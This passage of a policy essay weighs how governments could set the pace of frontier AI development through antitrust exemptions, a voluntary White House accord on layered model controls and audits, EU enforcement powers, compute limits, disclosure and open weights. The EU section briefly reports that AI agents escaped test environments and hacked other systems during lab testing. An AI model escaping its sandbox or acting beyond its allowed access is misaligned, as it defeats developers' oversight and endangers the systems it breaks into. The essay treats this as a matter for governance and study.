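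The companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means building a barrier against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and set out how companies could structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties want Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

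The critics have a good point about broad exemptions from competition law, which would allow companies to cooperate without obliging them to slow down. Companies could divide customers among themselves and keep developing AI just as fast. A narrow exemption for exchanging information about dangerous behaviour would carry much less risk, but it would not cover an agreement to limit the speed of development.

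A legal limit avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law has not made a deal with its rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for what developers should do when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, compares four arrangements. Each developer could pause voluntarily under public pressure, the developers could agree to pause together, they could all accept the verdict of one auditor, or the law could require them to run the tests and pause. Antitrust law is the biggest obstacle to the joint agreement and the shared auditor. A developer that pauses by itself breaks no antitrust law, but its rivals may continue.

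### Who should set the pace

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but objects to letting an industry design its own regulation. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. Other companies are helping to draft the rules too. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

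Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors can threaten heavy fines, which an evaluator at Anthropic cannot do. Anthropic also advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects an evaluator who earned a fifth as much for similar work to end up applying for one. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

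METR's work at Anthropic supports part of this. METR has publicly disagreed with the company, so an evaluator without legal powers can still be critical. But METR could not stop Anthropic from redacting its report. A government could fix much of this by giving evaluators a legal right to enter, inspect and publish, and by funding them through a compulsory fee on developers. The main American regulator of national banks already works roughly this way, charging the banks it supervises.

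A common rule can serve both companies and the public, because a catastrophe would ruin both. This is one reply to Karpf, who is suspicious of rules that companies want. In Gan's model, a rule that binds every lab raises the industry's expected value by making catastrophe less likely. It would also free computing power for customers, who would get more use out of existing models but wait longer for better ones.

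However, the pace that suits the companies may not suit everyone else. Gan's rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to other people and the benefits customers would get from AI. The public might want a slower pace because it would suffer most of the damage, or a faster one because some people are waiting for a cure. Companies can supply evidence for the decision about pace, but they have no special right to make it.

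### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
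- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, nobody can enforce them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

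The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on some with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

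Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Each lab can still decide how much computing power to use to make models more capable, so each gains as much as before from going faster. Turning the four layers into law would not change this, because each lab would still set its own pace.

The audits could make the race safer without slowing it, though the labs might offset some of the improvement by racing faster. Suppose better oversight made safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept putting 50% of their computing power into capability research, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But because the work would be less dangerous, the labs would raise that share to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%. The model leaves out the everyday problems a good auditor might catch, such as a test environment with an open connection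 to the internet.

The accord might reduce secrecy inside a company, since its directors would hear about problems from people other than the managers responsible. It does much less for outsiders, because companies need not publish the auditors' findings. Regular meetings among six of the industry's most powerful companies could also raise antitrust concerns.

### What the law already does

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for the most capable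 models, so it burdens small developers less than a uniform rule would.

The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act is weakest during testing, the stage outsiders know least about. The Commission can also keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it does not set a common pace for developers.

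American law is less demanding. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June 2026 federal order that created a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Existing antitrust and consumer laws also apply to AI companies, and Karpf cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan, who thinks the commission could enforce them much more aggressively.

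### Fewer developers, or a public one

Governments could also change who competes, what they have to work with, or what they compete for.

| Remedy | What it may reduce | What it may worsen | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Racing | Concentrated power | Someone outside can restrain the developer that remains |
| A cautious public developer | Racing | Concentrated political power | It replaces a competitor, and courts and legislators can control it |
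| Limits on compute | Racing, and the lead of the largest firms | Secrecy about chips and methods | The limits cover every major developer, and inspectors can see what the chips are doing |
| Mandatory disclosure | Secrecy | Racing | The public learns about dangers, and only regulators learn who is ahead |
| Wider release of weights | Market power and secrecy | Misuse | Defenders can cope with anything the model can do |
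| Several specific goals | Concentrated power, and racing for one prize | Racing in the fields that governments and firms value most | Investors, customers and governments pay for them |

Mergers would ease the race most directly. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff period. Each of four labs accepts an extra month of delay only if it lowers this sum by at least 0.106. The threshold falls to 0.083 with three labs and 0.050 with two. For a single lab, Gan's formula gives 0.0025, the same as for an industry under a common rule, because the lab has no rivals to beat and bears all the danger to the industry's profits. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a project that came close to AGI and to assist it instead. Keeping that promise would have been a consolidation of this kind.

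The drawback of having a single developer is that customers and governments would have no alternative. The US Defense Department could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its demands, but a single developer could impose its own terms, good or bad. Consolidation within one country would also do little to slow a race with foreign developers.

A cautious developer run by the government would leave the private companies in place, and Gan's results suggest that its example would not be enough. If one of three labs adopted the very slow pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of computing power they put into research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from binding all three. If one lab slows down only slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is most of what they stand to gain, but speed up when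 it is only a small part. A public developer that joined the race as a fourth competitor would probably help even less, because the other three would still be racing one another.

Public ownership would move decisions from shareholders to officials whom voters can remove. It would also give control of the most capable AI to a government that already has an army, which Forethought's researchers consider more dangerous than private ownership. Several countries could run the project together, as European countries run the physics laboratory CERN, so that no single leader controlled it.

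### Limits on compute

Modest limits on compute would not slow the race much, although compute is attractive to limit because governments can count chips more easily than ideas. In Gan's scenario, if labs halve the share of their computing power spent on capability research, from 50% to 25%, the time between automated programmers and AI that surpasses human scientists grows from 18 months to only about 22. The delay is small because the labs' stock of chips keeps growing, so slower labs reach each later stage with more of them. To add a full 12 months, every lab would have to cut its research share to 7.7%, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

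Inspectors would find such a rule hard to check, because companies run research and customer services on the same chips. A limit on the size of single training runs would be simpler but would leave much AI development unrestricted. Jared Kaplan's figures imply that a ceiling of 10^26 operations would have allowed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed ceiling, because developers need less compute each year to get the same result.

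Limits on compute could reduce concentration if they applied mainly to the largest companies, but increase it if governments gave a fixed number of licences to existing companies. They would also give developers a new reason to hide their chips and their most efficient methods. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that a limit could make a race between only a few firms more dangerous, so a government would need to know which kind of race it faced before deciding how much compute to take away.

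### Disclosure and open weights

Mandatory disclosure would reduce secrecy, but if companies had to publish the scores of their best internal models, a trailing developer might learn that it could still win by cutting corners. A regulator could avoid some of that danger by telling the public about accidents, failed safety tests, and each company's reasons for thinking its models safe, while keeping comparisons of rival companies' unreleased models to itself. The public would then depend on the regulator's judgement, so legislators would also need access to the full evidence.

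Releasing model weights more widely spreads power, because any company with enough chips could offer the model and no developer could cut off a customer it disliked. It also lets anyone remove the safeguards. That risk grows as models improve, because each release gives criminals the same abilities as everyone else. Developers could delay releasing a model's weights until software owners had used the model to find and repair flaws in their software. The delay works for flaws that people can repair, but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

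In Gan's model, publishing research findings immediately slows the race. Open weights are a different kind of openness, because they let other people use a finished AI model without teaching them how to build the next one.

### Several goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that researchers replace AGI with many specific goals. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* also rejects the industry's goal, calling AI "a fight about power, not progress" and arguing that people should contest how companies and governments use it. If developers competed to detect cancers earlier, predict floods or translate rare languages, they could not use a single prize to justify every sacrifice. More universities and small firms could take part, and the people affected could judge whether a system did what its makers had promised.

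DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how competition can work without much secrecy. Since 1994, its field has held a regular contest in which teams predict the shapes of the same proteins. Laboratories have worked out these shapes but not yet published them, so nobody can look up the answers. After AlphaFold won decisively in 2020, DeepMind published its method and code.

Few goals are as easy to measure, though, and a general model may do a specific job better than a specialised one. A developer that gave up general systems could lose customers to one that did not, so switching to specific goals raises the same coordination problem as slowing down. Governments could help by buying systems for particular jobs, paying for public tests and giving researchers computing power for work that the largest companies neglect.

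Specific goals can be dangerous too. Two countries could race to find flaws in software as hard as towards AGI, and the automation of AI research worries Amodei more than whether any particular system counts as AGI. Replacing AGI with narrower goals would make AI safer only if funders chose those goals partly based on what success would let people do.
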